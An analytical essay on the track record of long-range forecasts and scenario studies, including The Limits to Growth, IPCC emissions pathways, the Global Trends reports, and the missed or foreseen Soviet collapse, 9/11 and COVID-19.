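Scenarios can also match events because they have not yet had time to diverge. This is the main difficulty in judging *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The book, commissioned by the Club of Rome, presents 12 runs of a computer model under different assumptions. The model, World3, links population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the standard run, people carry on as before until resources become so hard to extract that too little capital is left for farming and industry. Output then falls, followed by population.

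Critics have often claimed that the book predicted that resources would run out by 1990. In fact the reversals come after 2000 in all of its graphs, as Herrington (2020) points out in *Update to limits to growth*. The researcher Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time the standard run fitted best. Herrington repeated the exercise with four runs from the 2004 version of the model:

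- the standard run, which ends in collapse because resources become scarce;
- a run with twice the resources, which ends in collapse because of pollution;
- a technology run, in which extraordinary innovation prevents collapse but becomes so expensive that there is still some decline;
- a stabilised-world run, in which people also choose smaller families and less industrial growth, and welfare stays high.

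She compared them with data on ten variables: population, birth rate, death rate, industrial output, food and services per person, non-renewable resources, persistent pollution, human welfare and ecological footprint. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she reports that the double-resources and technology runs fitted best, followed by the standard run and then the stabilised world. Turner had used an older version of the model and had not tested the double-resources run, so her result does not necessarily mean that the world had left the path he found.

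Herrington says she could not tell the two best runs apart, because for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. Her test was also lenient, which she thought necessary because the global data were rough. To pass, a run had to be within 20% of the latest observed value and within 50% of the observed rate of change, with an average error of no more than 20% over the whole period.

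Two runs can both pass the checks on the latest value and the rate of change even if one grows almost twice as fast as the other. For example, suppose an observed quantity rises from 100 to 110 in five years, while one run rises from 100 to 108 and another from 100 to 114. Their final values are 2% too low and 4% too high, and their rates of change are 20% too low and 40% too high. These errors are small enough that both runs would pass both checks.

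The runs had little time to separate, because the new policies in the stabilised world begin only in 2002 and Herrington's data end between 2015 and 2020. Where the units differed, she scaled the data to match the runs in 1990. Herrington writes that she could not name another model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead, but her measures compare the runs only with the data and with one another, not with a simple baseline such as extending the trends of 1990. The data therefore support the model's account of growth up to about 2020 but provide very little evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

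*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's inputs to fit recent data better. The recalibrated run still ends in collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. The better fit is not evidence for the collapse, because the researchers chose the inputs to produce that fit. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, points out that their graph implied a significant slump in the world economy by 2025, and that motor vehicle production has not followed their curve for industrial output. One industry is weak evidence against a model of the whole world, but data from the next few years should be a much harder test than anything so far.

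### Climate emissions scenarios

Researchers have criticized the emissions scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as both too low and too high. Raupach, Marland and colleagues (2007), in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions*, found that emissions had grown by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004. That was faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive of the scenarios written in the late 1990s, but the comparison covered only a few years of scenarios that ran to 2100.

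By 2020 critics mostly complained that the scenarios projected emissions that were too high. The argument centred on RCP8.5, climate modellers' highest pathway at the time, which many studies had described as business as usual. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that RCP8.5 would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended it, arguing that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway.

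Both could be right about the facts, because cumulative emissions respond slowly when the trend in annual emissions changes. Suppose annual emissions in a scenario start at 100 and grow by 2% a year, while actual emissions start at the same level, grow by 3% a year for seven years and then stop growing. After 15 years the two totals differ by only about 1%, even though annual emissions are still rising in the scenario and are flat in reality. The match in totals is useful for estimating how much warming emissions have already caused, but it is poor evidence about emissions in 2100.

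*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021) compared the scenarios without new climate policy with data from 2005 to 2017. It found that emissions were lower than projected largely because income per person had grown more slowly than the scenarios assumed. This is evidence against attributing the whole gap to climate policy, as the scenarios' defenders might.

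### When a warning changes the outcome

A conditional scenario describes what will happen if certain assumptions hold, for example that the government passes no new laws. If the government then does pass new laws, a mismatch between the scenario and events is not clearly an error. The scenario may even have been a success, if it was the reason for those laws. Craig and colleagues make this point about energy forecasts and, according to later interviews, some of those forecasts did influence policy.

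In 1988 the Dutch national environmental institute, RIVM, forecast that road traffic would emit 358 million kilograms of nitrogen oxides in 2010, slightly more than in 1985. RIVM counted only measures that were already in law or regulation, and at the time there were firm plans to fit the most effective catalytic converters only to heavier cars. The rules then became much stricter, and forecasts from the 1990s that included them were between 74 and 153 million kilograms. De Jong and Annema suggest that the gloomy forecast may have helped bring about the stricter rules.

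A government advisory council had made a more accurate forecast in 1977. It guessed that strict rules would come, and actual emissions in 2000 fell between its high and low scenarios. But a minister who relied on that guess might have concluded that the problem would solve itself. Annema and de Jong see this as the danger of assuming that governments will respond well to whatever happens. The congestion forecasts show the same danger, since they assumed roads and charges that never came and may have left ministers too complacent to do more.

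Forecasters who excuse a mismatch in this way need to show that an assumption failed and that its failure explains the error. To take credit for the better outcome, they also need to show that their warning helped change the policy.

The best evidence of how much policy changes contributed to a forecast's error comes from rerunning the original model with the policies that governments actually adopted. If the forecast was 200, the outcome was 100, and the model gives 120 with the real policies, then 80 of the 100 points of error came from the change in policy and 20 came from other mistakes. This is possible only if the forecasters recorded which policies they had assumed. De Jong and Annema found that Dutch forecasters often did.

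American energy forecasts do badly on this test. Dupree's 1975 forecast was far too high, even though it allowed for higher prices and new policies. Hudson and Jorgenson used the right prices and still made a similar error. New policies may explain part of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome, but not all of it.

Evidence that a warning caused a change in policy is harder to find. Researchers can look for it in cabinet papers, interviews with officials and the order of events. They can also check whether countries that never received the warning acted at the same time. This last check weakens the case that the Dutch pollution forecast changed policy, because de Jong and Annema note that European rules were the dominant influence on these emissions. The Netherlands might have had cleaner cars by 2010 even if RIVM had published nothing.

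The same questions will arise over *The Limits to Growth* if the collapse does not come. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) fitted World3 to data from 1995 to 2012 and found that people had invested more in reducing pollution and growing food than the double-resources run assumed. Defenders of the model could later argue that this investment prevented the collapse. But the paper did not run the fitted model forward to see whether the extra investment was enough to do that. Someone could do so now and publish the result before anyone knows which answer would help defend the model.

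## Projecting present concerns and rivalries into the future

American energy forecasters of the 1970s assumed that the relationships of their own time would last. Analysts of world politics tend to make a similar error, giving today's rivals, alliances and worries more weight in the future than the evidence warrants. This error is harder to spot in their work because they seldom use numbers.

The trade dispute between the United States and Japan in the early 1990s was real, but it was poor evidence for a coming war. When Americans were worried about Japanese competition, the book *The Coming War With Japan* revived the old idea that economic rivalry leads to war. Tangredi (2000) notes in *All Possible Wars?* that the forecasting firm Stratfor, which was heavily influenced by the book's authors, still expected growing friction between the two countries a decade later. In 2025 Japan was an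 American ally with about 50,000 US troops on its soil.

Extending a trend that people have measured for years is different from projecting present concerns into the future, and is often the best baseline available. In a twenty-year study of 284 experts and about 28,000 predictions, Tetlock found that political analysts were less accurate than simple extrapolation, according to The Washington Times (2012). *Limits of Prediction*, published by the CIA, likewise says that human predictions are on average not much more accurate than chance or simple actuarial models.

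Extending a trend and projecting a present concern are easy to confuse because both start from the present. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the forecast relies on decades of data, as an extended trend does, or mostly on the last few years of news.

### The Global Trends reports

The National Intelligence Council, the US intelligence community's centre for long-range analysis, has published a *Global Trends* report about every four years since 1997. Each looks roughly 15 to 20 years ahead. The first, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), came out of conferences with academics, journalists, business people and officials. It set out to present the most likely consequences of current trends and did not try to forecast surprises, on the grounds that sharp breaks with the past were rare.

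The table compares some claims from that edition and from the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) with what happened. The grades here and in the later table are this report's own. The table includes only selected claims, so the share that came true is not an overall hit rate for either publication.

| Target year | Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | North Korea is transformed within 15 years, which ends military tension in Korea | It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and shelled a South Korean island in 2010 | Wrong |
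| 2010 | Saddam Hussein no longer rules Iraq | A US-led invasion removed him in 2003 | Right |
| 2010 | Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, loses its dominance | It lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years | Right |
| 2010 | Moscow cannot easily win back authority from Russia's regions | Vladimir Putin had largely done so by the mid-2000s | Wrong |
| 2010 | Internal problems keep China from becoming East Asia's dominant military power | The United States was still stronger there | Right |
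| 2015 | World population reaches 7.2 billion | It was about 7.4 billion | Close |
| 2015 | The European Union absorbs at least 10 new members | It absorbed 13 | Right |
| 2015 | Russia's population may fall from 146 million to between 130 and 135 million | It was about 144 million, not counting Crimea | Wrong |
| 2015 | Russia cannot project significant conventional military power | It seized Crimea in 2014 and began bombing in Syria in 2015 | Wrong |
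| 2015 | World economic growth returns to the rates of the 1960s | It averaged about 3% a year, compared with over 5% in the 1960s | Wrong |
| 2015 | Most African states south of the Sahara miss out on global growth | The region's economy grew by about 5% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Wrong |

Many of the errors reflect the mood of the time. The council wrote about Russia after a decade of decline there, about the world economy at the top of a boom, and about Africa when the AIDS epidemic was at its most frightening. If the errors were random, we would expect more of them to go against that mood.

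North Korea is the most instructive miss because the council predicted change there. The country was starving in 1997, and many people expected the regime to fall. That year a CIA panel concluded that it would probably collapse within five years, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2006). A statement in *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) called the country "probably terminal". Tangredi wrote in 2000 that by all conceivable trends it should already have failed, and he took its survival as a warning against certainty in such work. In January 2023 the council published an estimate of how North Korea might use its nuclear weapons for leverage through 2030 (Federation of American Scientists, *National Intelligence Council*).

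A forecaster who ignored the news would have done better. Suppose we know only how long a regime has lasted, and we are equally likely to be looking at it at any point in its life. If it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is then *T*/(*T* + *t*). North Korea was 49 years old in 1997, so its chance of lasting at least another 15 years was 49/64, or about 77%.

The same rule would have been misleading for the PRI. The party had ruled Mexico for 68 years, so the rule would have put its chance of staying in power until 2010 at 68/81, or 84%. The council was right to set such a baseline aside, because it had specific evidence about how the party could lose. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in July 1997, between the first version of the report and the public one in November. On North Korea, the council had plenty of evidence of economic misery but much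 less evidence that misery would bring down a police state.

The council relied on different kinds of evidence for different topics, which explains part of the pattern. *Global Trends 2015* describes its judgements about population and natural resources as mostly extrapolation, which deserved fairly high confidence, and those about economics, technology and conflict as more speculative summaries of expert opinion. Its projection of world population was close. Its projection for Russia was not, and assuming no change would have been more accurate.

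*What we got wrong*, by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), attributes the council's underestimate of Russia's power to a bias towards the conditions of the 1990s, a loss of expertise on Russia in Washington after the Cold War, and too much attention to the Russian economy, whose weakness did not hold back Moscow's ambitions. The council correctly expected Russia to drift towards authoritarian rule, try to regain influence over former Soviet republics, and use Ukraine's dependence on Russian energy to put pressure on the country. But it wrongly thought that a poor country could not act on such aims.

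Hope can distort a forecast just as worry can. The EUISS also criticises a 2012 European Union report, written just after the Arab Spring, which predicted that conditions would become more favourable to democracy and that the use of force would lose legitimacy. In 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### How the later editions changed

The council's 1997 edition forecast sustained growth in East Asia. Thailand's currency had already collapsed in July 1997 when the council reissued the report that November, the month in which South Korea asked for an international rescue. The council added a note that the events of 1997 supported its judgements. In a 2000 review of the edition, it admitted that it had not foreseen the financial crisis of 1997–98.

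Most of the changes in the 2000 edition reflected events of the preceding four years. The council gave more weight to globalisation and information technology, took account of economic obstacles in East Asia, and became more pessimistic about Africa because of AIDS. It also added American dominance as a separate force, since many countries were by then debating "US hegemony". Updating on new evidence is sensible, but the previous four years provide only a small part of the evidence about the next fifteen.

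*Mapping the Global Future* (2004), the National Intelligence Council's edition for 2020, has chapters on "Rising Powers" and "Pervasive Insecurity". It expected China and India to become major global players, and both did, though India to a lesser extent. One of its fictional scenarios, written three years after the September 2001 attacks, described a new caliphate that drew Muslims' loyalty across borders. The jihadist group Islamic State did proclaim a caliphate in 2014, but by 2019 it had lost all its territory in Iraq and Syria. A forecast based on a present worry can therefore predict an event correctly but misjudge how much it will matter.

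In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the council expected a world of several competing powers by 2025. In 2025 the United States produced about 26% of world output at market prices, slightly more than in 2008. China's share had risen from 7% to about 17%, and India's was still below 4%. The council was right that the American lead would shrink, but the United States and China had much larger economies than any other country.

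The National Intelligence Council also changed how it described its work. In 1997 it wanted to present what was most likely, but in 2008 its chairman introduced *Global Trends 2025* by denying that it was "an exercise in prediction". That disclaimer fits the later editions, which offered a range of possibilities, better than it would fit the first.

### Horowitz and Tetlock's critique, and the replies

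The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Tetlock reviewed the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. In an extract published by The Monkey Cage as *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, they write that most experts do only marginally better than chance five years ahead, and they question how much better anyone can do 15 to 20 years ahead. They wanted the council to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures and run experiments on ways to improve them. They also argued that a government that routinely makes multibillion-dollar decisions could justify spending millions on even a small gain in accuracy.

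Horowitz told the Washington Times that the most common fault in such reports was to treat conventional wisdom as a blueprint for the long-term future, and the paper gave the 2000 growth forecast as an example. His criticism is consistent with Tetlock's finding that simple extrapolation beats experts, because the council extended the optimism of the boom instead of the long-run average. World output grew by about 4.5% in 2000 but by only about 3% a year over the previous twenty years. It then grew by about 3% a year from 2001 to 2015, so extending the twenty-year average would have been almost exactly right.

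Some of the criticism has been careless. In *Global Trends 2015*, the council wrote that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States, and it expected unconventional attacks to become the main kind of threat to the American homeland. The Washington Times article nevertheless claims that the report did not mention the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. The report also listed a sustained American downturn, brought on by the trade deficit and low savings, among five things that could spoil its growth forecast. The 1997 edition forecast 2% income growth for the world as a whole, and only until 2010, but Joshua Foust, quoted by James Joyner of the Atlantic Council, faults it for promising endless 2% growth to the Western world.

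The political scientist Jon Western doubted in Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012) that slightly better probabilities would make the country safer. He pointed out that governments act on forecasts and so change the outcome, and he feared that officials would come to trust the forecasts too much. He thought such exercises reveal more about the present than the future, and are useful because they force analysts to state assumptions they usually leave unspoken.

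Western's last point defends the exercise well, but it also supports the critics. If a report mostly records what analysts believe now, officials shouldn't use it as independent evidence about 2030. His worry about false confidence seems to apply more to the existing prose than to probabilities. The council stated flatly that North Korea would be transformed, and readers couldn't tell whether it meant a 60% or a 95% chance.

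Joyner defended the reports because governments take so long to buy weapons and train people that they have to plan for some future. He thought Americans would have been better prepared for Iraq and Afghanistan if they had listened to early warnings about non-state groups. Foust thought any specific prediction would almost certainly be wrong, but that the reports could help leaders build more adaptable institutions. He also observed that officials hardly ever cite the reports to justify a decision. If he is right, the wrong predictions did little direct harm, though the reports probably did little direct good either.

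Tetlock also warned that forecasters embarrassed by a miss may stop making predictions, a danger he calls "accountability ping-pong." The council's growing reluctance to call its work prediction could be an example, though it may simply have come to prefer scenarios. Either way, outsiders find the later editions harder to grade. Wirtz and George found several analytical biases in the 2025 edition. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), they complained that scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time studying why such estimates succeed or fail.

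### What 36 security studies agreed on

The Hart-Rudman Commission, a bipartisan panel on American national security, compared 20 scenario studies in a 1999 addendum and found that they mostly extrapolated current concerns, as the council did. The finding was about the studies' method, because nobody could yet compare the scenarios with what happened. The commission itself warned that year of deadly attacks on American soil.

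Tangredi, a US Navy captain at the National Defense University, made a larger comparison to help the Pentagon prepare its 2001 defence review. He compared 36 studies of the period up to 2025, nearly all published between 1996 and 2000, subject by subject. Most of the studies agreed on 16 points, and there was no clear majority on nine others. He then looked for dissent in more than 300 other sources. He presented the agreed points as a starting point for planning, not as predictions, but they are clear enough to compare with the world of 2025.

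| Agreed point | The world in 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No ideology rivals democracy as communism did | No state was spreading a rival creed on that scale | Right |
| No military coalition rivals the United States | Russia and North Korea had a defence treaty and had fought together against Ukraine; China helped Russia economically but stayed out of the war | Partly right |
| No rival can sustain conventional forces around the world | China had a very large navy but few overseas bases | Right |
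| Economic rivals challenge the United States, but without war | The United States and China fought over tariffs only | Right |
| Enemies are likely to use weapons of mass destruction in large-scale combat with US forces | Iraq used none in 2003, and no enemy had done so since | Wrong |
| Useful military intelligence is on sale commercially | Private companies sold detailed satellite images of the war in Ukraine | Right |

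Three of the four points marked right mainly said that the situation in 2000 would continue, so anyone who assumed no change would have got them right too. The fourth did forecast a change, although one detail was wrong. According to *Future Security Environment 2001-2025*, Tangredi's own summary, most of the studies expected suppliers to cut off such information once fighting began. In Ukraine, suppliers mostly kept selling it.

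The studies did worse when they forecast political change. Most expected the number of democracies to increase gradually, but the monitoring group Freedom House reported a decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. They also argued that trade and membership of Western-backed institutions would discourage Russia and China from joining forces against the United States. Russia had recently joined the G7 group of rich democracies in what became the G8, and China was about to enter the World Trade Organization. But the G7 countries excluded Russia in 2014, and China's trade with the West did not stop China and Russia from drawing closer.

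A dissenting study by Jacquelyn Davis and Michael Sweeney came closer to what happened. In one of their scenarios, an assertive China was loosely allied with a much weaker, authoritarian Russia. They called it perhaps the least likely of their scenarios for 2025, and they expected a crisis over Taiwan around 2010 to bring it about. Their example doesn't show that dissenters generally forecast better, because almost every agreed point had a dissenter, and the one who expected more conflict between the United States and Japan was wrong.

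The studies agreed that regional powers might challenge the United States militarily, but disagreed over whether the challenger would be China, Russia or a "rogue state" such as Iraq. They therefore gave a planner in 2000 no agreed answer to the most important question, which was which country to prepare for. By 2025 most American strategists would have named China, and *AI 2027* put a US–Chinese race at the centre of its story.

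The Pentagon's 1997 defence review planned for the enemies the United States already had. It assumed that the country might have to fight two major wars at about the same time, one in Korea and one in the Persian Gulf. Tangredi criticised the review for not considering any regional opponent stronger than Iraq or North Korea. The United States did invade Iraq six years later, so the concern had some basis. But major weapons often stay in service for thirty years or more, and preparing to fight Iraq poorly prepares a military to fight China.

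### RAND's games of 1962

Present assumptions can also limit the choices planners consider. In 1962 researchers at RAND played a game called SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation) six times. One side planned American forces over ten years and the other planned Soviet forces. Each side was given policies, budgets and limited intelligence about its opponent. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compares the forces the players built with the two countries' actual forces.

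They gave four main reasons for the differences: unforeseen policy changes, unforeseen technology, too few choices for players, and weapons that appeared and disappeared too quickly. The limited choices matter most here. Players have only the options the designers thought of, so a game designed in 1962 would leave out weapons and policies that nobody had yet imagined, however well people played it.

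The players also made the opposite error, overestimating the speed of change. They retired old weapons and introduced new ones with none of the usual delays, and forgot that armed forces find secondary uses for ageing equipment. The American B-52 bomber, for example, entered service in 1955 and was still flying in 2025. A general rule of expecting more change would have made this part of their work worse.

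Brown and Paxson stress that RAND used the games to familiarise people with strategic planning and never meant them as forecasts. The players worked out rational responses to the policies they were given and did not try to imitate bureaucratic struggles. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well RAND could forecast, though it helps show what a strategic exercise leaves out when it assumes rational players.

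### Is agreement evidence?

Agreement among most of 36 studies is stronger evidence for their conclusion if the studies could have made different mistakes. Averaging reduces random errors, as it did for Tetlock's forecasters, but it does not reduce an error that everyone shares.

Suppose that 36 studies each estimate the same quantity, and their errors are of the same typical size. If the correlation between any two studies' errors is *r*, averaging multiplies the typical error by

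√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/36)

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the average has a sixth of a single study's error. If *r* is 0.5, the average has 72% of a single study's error, and adding a thousand more studies would reduce that only to 71%. Nobody has measured *r* for the security studies, but there are reasons to think it was high.

The studies appeared within a few years of each other, mostly in one country, and dealt with the same events. The institutions behind them also overlapped. The institute that published Tangredi's survey had organised the conferences behind *Global Trends 2010*, and he describes that report as the parent analysis of the Pentagon's 1997 review, one of his 36 studies. But he also complained that many of the authors started from scratch and took little interest in earlier work. That makes copying less likely, though people working separately from the same news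 can still reach the same wrong answer.

North Korea is the clearest example. The council, the CIA's panel and the National Defense Panel, which Congress had set up to critique the Pentagon's review, all expected the peninsula to change greatly. They were all looking at the same failing economy, a few years after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. Their agreement showed that the inference seemed natural in 1997 but added little evidence that it was correct.

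Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people who have different information or reasons to disagree, or who wrote in different decades. A reader can also check whether a forecast changes with the news. In 2000, during an American boom, the National Intelligence Council expected American influence to be unparalleled in 2015. In 2008, during a financial crisis and an unpopular war in Iraq, it expected several powers to share influence by 2025. Both forecasts could have been right, since they covered different years. But the slow forces that determine a country's power, such as population, education and productivity, had changed much less in those eight years than the forecast had.

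## Discontinuities: what it means to miss one

A discontinuity is a lasting break in an important trend or structure. The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a clear example, because one state became fifteen and the United States lost the opponent that had shaped its military planning for more than forty years. An AI takeover would also be a discontinuity. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), an article by seven scenario researchers, excludes shocks after which a society returns to its old path. A stock market crash would not count if prices and investment were back on their earlier course two years later.

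Critics who complain that a scenario exercise missed a discontinuity can mean three different things: nobody involved imagined that kind of event, somebody did but the team left it out of the published scenarios, or the published scenarios included it and readers did not change their plans. More imagination would not help a team that had already thought of the event, and a better report would not help if nobody acted on it.

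Omission is easier to prove than a failure of imagination, which leaves no documents behind. According to the seven researchers, the IPCC explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from the emissions scenarios it published in 2000, although others had written some. Omission can also happen gradually. For *Accommodating or compromising change* (2011), researchers observed professional futurists at work. The futurists set out to describe a future quite unlike the past, but drifted back to treating it as a continuation of history.

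According to the European Environment Agency, Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell, reported that the company's early scenarios attracted much interest but did not affect managers' decisions.

### Which studies included a break

*The Future Shocks* (van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, 2005) examined how 22 scenario studies handled discontinuities. The European Environment Agency reports that half of the studies contained none. Of the eleven that included discontinuities, ten used intuitive methods, which rely on group discussion and qualitative judgement instead of a formal procedure. No study based on a computer model contained a discontinuity. Seven of the eleven aimed to raise awareness, and the other four to show readers where they could influence the future.

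Ten of the eleven studies with a discontinuity used intuitive methods, but the significance of that depends on how common those methods were among the eleven studies without one. If nine of those were also intuitive, then 10 of 19 intuitive studies would have contained a discontinuity, compared with 1 of 3 formal ones, and a difference like that could easily be chance. The count also doesn't measure whether anything like these discontinuities later happened.

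The finding about models is more convincing because modellers usually fit equations to past data and assume that the same relationships will hold in future, which is how the American energy forecasters went wrong. But a model can produce a break if it includes the right feedbacks. Several runs of World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, end in collapse, and the seven researchers recommend models of that type. Even World3 can show only breaks that follow from its own equations, so it would miss one that changed the relationships themselves.

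Teams have other reasons to prefer continuity. Scientists dislike making claims they cannot support with data. Governments often take part in global assessments, and they are unlikely to all accept a scenario in which one of them collapses.

### How the two-by-two grid removes contradictory futures

Postma and Liebl argued in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* (2005) that the standard scenario method can itself filter out surprises. Planners who use it require each scenario to be internally consistent, with a cause for every development. They judge consistency by their current beliefs about causes, but a discontinuity often proves those beliefs wrong. The method also works badly when a trend and its opposite happen at the same time.

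In a hypothetical example, a planning team in 1980 wants to know what the large communist countries might look like in 2005. It chooses two uncertainties, how the economy works and whether rival parties can compete for power, and draws the usual two-by-two grid.

| | One party keeps its monopoly | Rival parties compete |
|---|---|---|
| The state plans the economy | Kept: "More of the same" | Dropped: voters would throw out the planners |
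| Markets set most prices | Dropped: a new middle class would demand the vote | Kept: "Joining the West" |

The team drops two corners because they seem contradictory, leaving one scenario in which nothing changes and another in which the communist countries come to resemble the team's own. China in 2005 was in the bottom left corner, one of the two the team had dropped.

Restoring that corner would not fix every problem with the grid. In China, private companies grew quickly while the state kept control of the largest banks, but a team using an axis from "plan" to "market" has to choose between the two. The grid also had no place for the collapse of the Soviet Union, because neither axis concerned whether the country would still exist.

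The losses grow when a team considers more uncertainties. Six questions with two possible answers each give 64 combinations. Deciding that two answers cannot go together removes 16 of them. Three such decisions, each about a separate pair of questions, leave 27. If even one of those decisions is wrong, what happens may be among the 37 combinations the team threw away.

Postma and Liebl suggest deliberately writing some inconsistent scenarios. The team in the example would then have had to ask how a one-party state could run a market economy. It might have realised that the party could tolerate private business as long as it controlled the army, the courts and the banks. The drawback is that relaxing the demand for consistency also lets in impossible scenarios, such as one in which a country closes all its power stations, imports no electricity and doubles its electricity use. Another of their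 remedies, building scenarios up from individual trends, has a reputation for taking too long.

### The Soviet Union

A forecaster can foresee a kind of event by recognising that something like it could happen. Foreseeing the event itself also requires getting enough details right, such as when and how it will happen and who will carry it out, for readers to prepare for it.

Few people foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union. In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), van Notten wrote that 25 years earlier few Europeans would have predicted the collapse of communism or a reunited Germany with Berlin as its capital. *New World Coming* (1999), by the staff of the Hart-Rudman Commission (officially the United States Commission on National Security/21st Century), made a similar point. The report noted that in 1974 the United States had just lost a war, while the Soviet Union was "steadily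 augmenting its strategic military clout". Not many people then expected the American dominance of 1999.

Some writers did predict the Soviet collapse. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published the essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, in which he expected a war with China to bring the country down and its national republics to break away. The war never came, but the republics did break away in 1991, only seven years after the date in his title. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted the fall of the Soviet system, partly because infant mortality there was rising.

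Whether such a warning is useful depends on the decision. A Western general who prepared for Amalrik's version would have watched the Chinese border. But a government that thought the Soviet Union might break up could have asked who would then control its nuclear weapons. The breakup in 1991 left those weapons in four countries, and a government could have planned for that without knowing the cause or the year.

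### The attacks of September 2001

*New World Coming* (Grier, 1999), a magazine article named after the Hart-Rudman report, quoted the report's warning that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers." The commission was looking 25 years ahead, but almost exactly two years later, terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania.

The commission was right about the place, the scale and, in part, the attackers, but wrong about the weapon. Its staff expected terrorists who might be independent or backed by a state, and wrote of "subnational groups using genetically engineered pathogens against American cities". The commissioners also imagined a cyberattack on air traffic control on a foggy morning, with 200 jetliners about to land, but apparently didn't consider that airliners could be used as weapons.

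Other officials had considered suicide hijackings before the 9/11 attacks. *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a collection of excerpts from the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a paper that the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office wrote in August 1999. The paper listed a few ways in which Osama bin Laden's followers might hijack an aircraft, including a "suicide hijacking operation", which the analysts judged unlikely and called a last resort. Staff at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, had considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon.

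According to press coverage reposted on the blog This Modern World, the FAA told airports in the spring of 2001 that a hijacker who wanted to "commit suicide in a spectacular explosion" would probably prefer a domestic flight. The 9/11 Commission found that such intelligence had not led to significant increases in security. Officials had imagined this method and described it in writing, but they thought it improbable and left their precautions much as they were.

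The broad warning and the narrow one supported different precautions. Hart-Rudman's broad warning was enough to justify a homeland security agency, which the commission proposed in early 2001 and Congress created in November 2002. But someone who took its warning about engineered diseases literally would have bought vaccines. Only the FAA's narrower scenario gave airlines a reason to fit stronger cockpit doors and stop training crews to cooperate with hijackers.

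### COVID-19

Pandemics are easier to foresee as a kind of event because they recur. Influenza pandemics occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about one every 30 years between 1900 and 2019. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any 25-year period is 1 − (29/30)²⁵, or about 57%, so simply predicting a pandemic within 25 years should be right more often than not.

Many of the earlier warnings were no more specific than that. In their 1999 foreword, Hart and Rudman listed "the spread of disease" among several things that could damage American society. Van Notten said the SARS and bird flu outbreaks had made people feel vulnerable to sudden disruption. The National Intelligence Council came closer in its 2008 edition, which described a global pandemic of a new respiratory illness and named the SARS coronavirus as one possible source.

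Even a small difference between the expected pandemic and the actual one could matter. The official inquiry into the British response concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned for influenza, and its plans concentrated on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread. Stockpiled influenza drugs were no use against the coronavirus, although stockpiled masks would have helped against either disease.

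Whether COVID-19 was a discontinuity is also debatable. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 but passed its 2019 level the following year, and global life expectancy had recovered by 2023. The seven researchers treat the pandemic as a leading example of discontinuity, but on those two measures it looks more like the passing shocks they exclude. Working from home fits their definition better, because it remained far more common than before the pandemic.

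They complain that after the 2008 recession many scenario analysts decided that such short-lived events had little effect on long-term patterns. The pandemic, too, may have little long-term effect on total output. But a scenario that left it out would not have helped a hospital prepare for 2020, even if the scenario proves accurate about 2050.

### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, writing about Pearl Harbor, observed that it is much easier to tell which signals mattered after an attack has happened. *The 9/11 Commission Report* quotes her in "Foresight—and Hindsight", the chapter that the FAA excerpts come from. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been just one more speculative theory.

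A successful warning is weak evidence of foresight if it was one of many. Suppose an institute with no special insight issues 20 unrelated warnings, each with a 5% chance of matching some event in the next 25 years. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and people will remember the hit and forget the misses. If the institute had issued only two such warnings, the chance of a lucky hit would be about 10%, so a success would be much better evidence that it knew something.

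A fair assessment therefore needs the whole list of warnings. Grier reproduces the Hart-Rudman Commission's 14 main conclusions. Some were very safe, such as that energy would remain strategically important and that the essence of war would not change. But the first was that the United States would become more vulnerable to attack at home, and the commission called deaths on American soil likely. The commission deserves some credit for giving this warning such prominence, though less than it seems to deserve when people repeat the quotation on its own.

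Its warning about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons counts against it, because by the end of 2025 nobody had used any of them to kill large numbers of Americans at home. The closest case was the anthrax letters that killed five people in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent them.

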